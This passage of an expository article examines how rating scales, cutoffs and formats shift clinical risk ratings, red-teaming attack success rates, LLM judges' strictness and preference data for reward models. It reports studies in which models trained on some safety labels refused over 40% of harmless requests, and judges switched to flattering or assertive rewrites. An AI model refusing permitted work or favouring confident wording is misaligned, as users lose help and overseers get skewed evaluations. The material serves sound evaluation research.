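Both scales put the cases in the same order, including the tie between cases 3 and 4. But a hospital that treated every patient at .30 or above as high-risk would flag five patients on the first scale and two on the second. The mean also falls from .41 to .19, so a hospital that switched from the first scale to the second would seem to have halved the danger from its patients.

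Mixing the scales also changes the order. Case 2 rates higher than case 3 on both scales, but if one clinician rates case 2 on the second scale (.35) and a colleague rates case 3 on the first (.52), case 3 looks more dangerous. Of the 27 pairs with a definite order, 14 reverse when the more dangerous patient is rated on the second scale and the other patient on the first. If a coin toss decided each patient's scale, three or four pairs would be reversed on average. A developer who merges two public data sets, or redesigns the rating form halfway through a project, could reverse rankings in the same way.

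A pure level shift can't affect a comparison between two items rated in the same format, but it can affect thresholds, averages and pooled data. Even within one format, comparing averages can mislead. Suppose one ward has patients 1 and 5 and another has patients 3 and 7. On the first scale both wards average .39, while on the second they average .205 and .16. The patients are in the same order on both scales, but the gaps between them differ, which changes how the averages compare.

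### Where the cutoff goes

AI developers often test a model by red teaming, or trying to make it produce something harmful. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One evaluator used GPT-4o to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

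Another version had GPT-4o give scores from 0 to 10, and its success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% wherever the researchers put the cutoff. Most of the scores were 0 or 10, so moving the cutoff changed few labels. The effect of a level shift therefore depends on how many items score near the cutoff.

A judge can flag the right number of replies and still mislabel many of them. With the cutoff at 3, the judge using the 1–5 scale flagged 48 replies, as many as the researcher who labelled them by hand. But it missed 16 of the researcher's 48 and flagged 16 that the researcher had not.

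The counselling benchmark by Lee and colleagues has a much lower cutoff of 2 out of 5. In one example of a 2, a client believes coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the AI counsellor gently suggests there may be other explanations. With this cutoff, 91.4% to 99.7% of attacks succeeded against the eight models tested. A 2 and a 5 both count as successes, so the rate doesn't show how many conversations were dangerous.

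The same run also couldn't provide the rate for a cutoff of 3, because the software stopped revising the simulated client's approach once the judge gave at least a 2. Some conversations that ended with a 2 might have reached a 3 with another attempt. The threshold therefore affected which conversations the benchmark produced as well as how it labelled them.

Two models can have nearly equal average scores but very different failure rates, so reporting only the average can hide how often a model fails. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians score medical answers from 13 language models for harmlessness, from −2 to +2, and counted −1 or lower as a failure. Meditron, a medical version of Llama 3.3, averaged 0.93 with a failure rate of 14.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.92 with a failure rate of 7.2%. The models answered different sets of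 questions, so these results don't show that Gemini is safer.

Level may matter less to researchers who only want to compare models. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), automatic safety judges agreed only moderately about individual answers (kappas of .47 to .66 between pairs of judges) but showed generally consistent trends over many answers.

That reassurance holds only if the judges differ mainly in how strict they are overall. In the red-teaming study, attacks on the two Llama models had similar success rates according to the human labels (4.2% and 5.0%). One classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the classifiers disagreed about which model was easier to attack. The first missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, problems that moving a threshold wouldn't fix.

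### Equal correlations, different strictness

Correlations don't measure differences in rater strictness, and an audit of essay marking shows how large those differences can be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Four of the models appear below.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
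|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

All twelve correlations fell between .47 and .56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. On four sets of English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

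Amazon's Nova Lite scored the Brazilian essays an average of 148 points below the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's, while only 1% did the reverse.

The same difference in strictness might change fewer labels for harm than for essays, because most replies to ordinary questions are harmless and probably score well below any threshold, whereas many essays have middling scores. The point about correlations still applies to any rating, because it is arithmetic.

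Researchers can easily report the missing information. *StereoTales* (2026) compares 23 LLM judges with people who rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations, and it reports each judge's correlation with people's ratings as well as the intercept and slope of the line relating the two. These show whether the judge scores high or low and whether it stretches or squeezes the scale. The judges tended not to give the top rating of 5, so a threshold of 5 could miss items that people consider extremely harmful, even for a judge with a high correlation.

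### What pairs keep and discard

Developers who train a model on preferences need to know only which of two responses is better. If they derive the preferences from ratings, a question format that raises or lowers every rating by the same amount doesn't change the preferences. Both scales in the clinicians' study give the same order for 27 pairs and the same single tie.

A coarser scale creates more ties, and a level shift can change which pairs are tied. Suppose a developer keeps only the labels "high-risk" and "not high-risk", with the threshold at .30. Labels from the first scale then order 15 of the 28 pairs and labels from the second order 12, but only six pairs are in both sets. Two developers could therefore get mostly different training data from clinicians who agreed completely about the order.

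Raters often give two answers the same score. Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians choose the better of two answers and also score both for harmlessness. In 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer had the higher harmlessness score 54% of the time, the same score 42% of the time and a lower score 4% of the time.

To learn from pairs, developers often train a reward model, which gives each response a score, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

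probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores 5 and response B scores 4, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 73%. Scores of −5 and −6 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A single preference doesn't record whether the preferred response was slightly safer or far safer. The trained scores preserve the order of the responses and, if the data include many comparisons of similar responses, some information about how strongly raters favour one over the other.

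Preference data don't preserve the absolute level of the scores. Raters compare two responses to the same request, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that request would fit the data equally well. The preferences therefore don't establish a score above which a response is safe. The basic formula also can't represent ties, and Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) removed them before training in *Peering Through Preferences*.

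Preference labels don't record how harmful each response is, which matters when both are bad. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety preferences, to be unsafe. Raters had marked the safer of two responses, which could still be harmful. In another collection, HH-RLHF, GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected responses to be safe.

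Keeping only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in the two collections, or 11.8%. This filter adds what preference data lacks, a judgment of whether each response is safe, but it also brings back a pass-or-fail threshold, because a stricter judge than GPT-4o-mini would have kept a different set of pairs.

### Whether to ask for comparisons instead

When raters choose between two responses, their choices often differ from those implied by ratings. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people and GPT-3.5 rated responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, including harmlessness. In a separate task, they compared pairs of responses and could call the two equal.

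| Result of rating and comparing the same pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie both times | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in just over a third of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5. Random guessing would make them differ in half.

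Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table's results for people the same way gives 63.1%. This rough comparison suggests that changing the format may reduce agreement no more than changing the rater does.

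The format used for testing may also favour models trained on the same format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. With only 553 test prompts, that 0.7-point difference is too small to show that ratings favour the model trained on ratings.

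Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that comparisons are also easier to sway than separate scores. They had the losing response in each pair rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. Four LLM judges then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately.

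Part of the reason may be that the judges rarely declare ties. When two responses followed all the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A judge that picks a winner between equally good responses has to choose on some other basis, such as a confident tone.

The judges' scores still ranked responses that followed the instructions above responses that broke them, even when the worse response sounded more assertive, so the scores weren't hard to sway just because the judges gave every response the same score. In direct comparisons, the assertive tone sharply reduced accuracy, especially when the worse response broke only one or two of three instructions. But the test didn't involve harm, and the judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old.

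Preferences can also be circular. Tripathi and colleagues found that in 10.8% of the cases they examined, Llama 3 8B preferred A to B and B to C on general quality but did not prefer A to C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce that pattern.

Clinicians' preferences have a related weakness. Elhassan and colleagues found that an answer's length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than its accuracy and harmlessness did. But the clinicians were choosing the better answer rather than the safer one, and a clear and complete answer may well be better for a patient. The researchers adjusted their ranking of models by reversing any preference for an answer with a lower accuracy or harmlessness score. At the rates they report, this adjustment would change about 6% of pairs at most and leave the many ties unchanged.

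Errors in preference data can reach the trained model, however the preferences are collected. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares models trained on the same 465 pairs with two different sets of labels. The models refused 45.6% of harmless requests after training on an LLM judge's labels and 40.5% after training on the alternative labels. Both refused about 85% of toxic requests. The labels differed in their source rather than in question format, but a format that changed as many preferences could have a similar effect.

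### Making ratings from two formats comparable

One remedy is to describe what each grade means. Elhassan and colleagues define −1 as materially misleading or clinically unsafe content, so the threshold would keep its meaning if somebody renumbered the scale. In the red-teaming study, judges agreed slightly better with the human labels when their prompts stated criteria for harm. Kappa was .71 with criteria and .65 without for judges that gave scores, and .81 and .76 for yes-or-no judges, although Wan and colleagues note that the prompts also differed in other ways. But descriptions don't make raters equally strict. All twelve essay judges used the same official marking criteria and still ended up 219 points apart.

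Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each format. A threshold of .10 on the clinicians' second scale flags the same five patients as .30 on the first. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a system that scores content from 0 to 100. The threshold for each benchmark is the one with the highest F1 score on its validation data, where available, and it stays fixed for the test. Choosing a threshold this way requires a sample with trusted labels, and the sample has to be large when harm is rare. In the red-teaming study, only 48 of the 1,040 replies were harmful according to the human labels. Separate thresholds also don't correct the effect of format on averages or pooled ratings.

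Linking the two scales can help with all three. Raters judge a shared set of items in both formats, and the developer uses those ratings to convert one scale to the other. The simplest method adds the average difference. A more flexible one also matches the spread of the ratings:

converted rating = mean on scale 1 + (SD on scale 1 / SD on scale 2) × (rating on scale 2 − mean on scale 2)

Suppose only cases 1, 3, 5 and 7 had ratings on both of the clinicians' scales. The mean ratings for these cases on the two scales are .39 and .1825, and the ratio of the standard deviations is 1.305. The table shows how well each method predicts the first-scale ratings of the other four cases.

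| Case | Rating on scale 2 | Adding the average difference | Matching the spread too | Actual rating on scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .35 | .56 | .61 | .62 |
| 4 | .27 | .48 | .50 | .52 |
| 6 | .04 | .25 | .20 | .22 |
| 8 | .15 | .36 | .35 | .39 |

The average error falls from .24 without conversion to .04 with the first method and .02 with the second, and all four patients are then on the correct side of .30. The link doesn't show which scale is closer to the true chance of violence, so someone still has to decide what .30 should mean.

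These numbers are averages over many clinicians, which makes linking look easier than it usually is. Sunkavalli tested linking by using shared essays to convert each judge's scores to the human scale. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 shared essays and 160 with 100. Matching the spread of scores as well brought it down to 154. Linking corrected Nova Lite's general strictness but not how it scored particular essays. At the pass mark of 600, its wrongful fails dropped from 56% of essays to 10%, but its wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%.

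A link made for one judge or format may not work for another. When the judges gave each essay one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became stricter and others more lenient, with changes of up to 0.79 standard deviations. A link can also stop working when a model is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so combining their scores would have shown a false decline in students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest change required about 100 essays.

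Linking also assumes that both formats measure the same quantity, so it can't turn probability ratings into severity grades.
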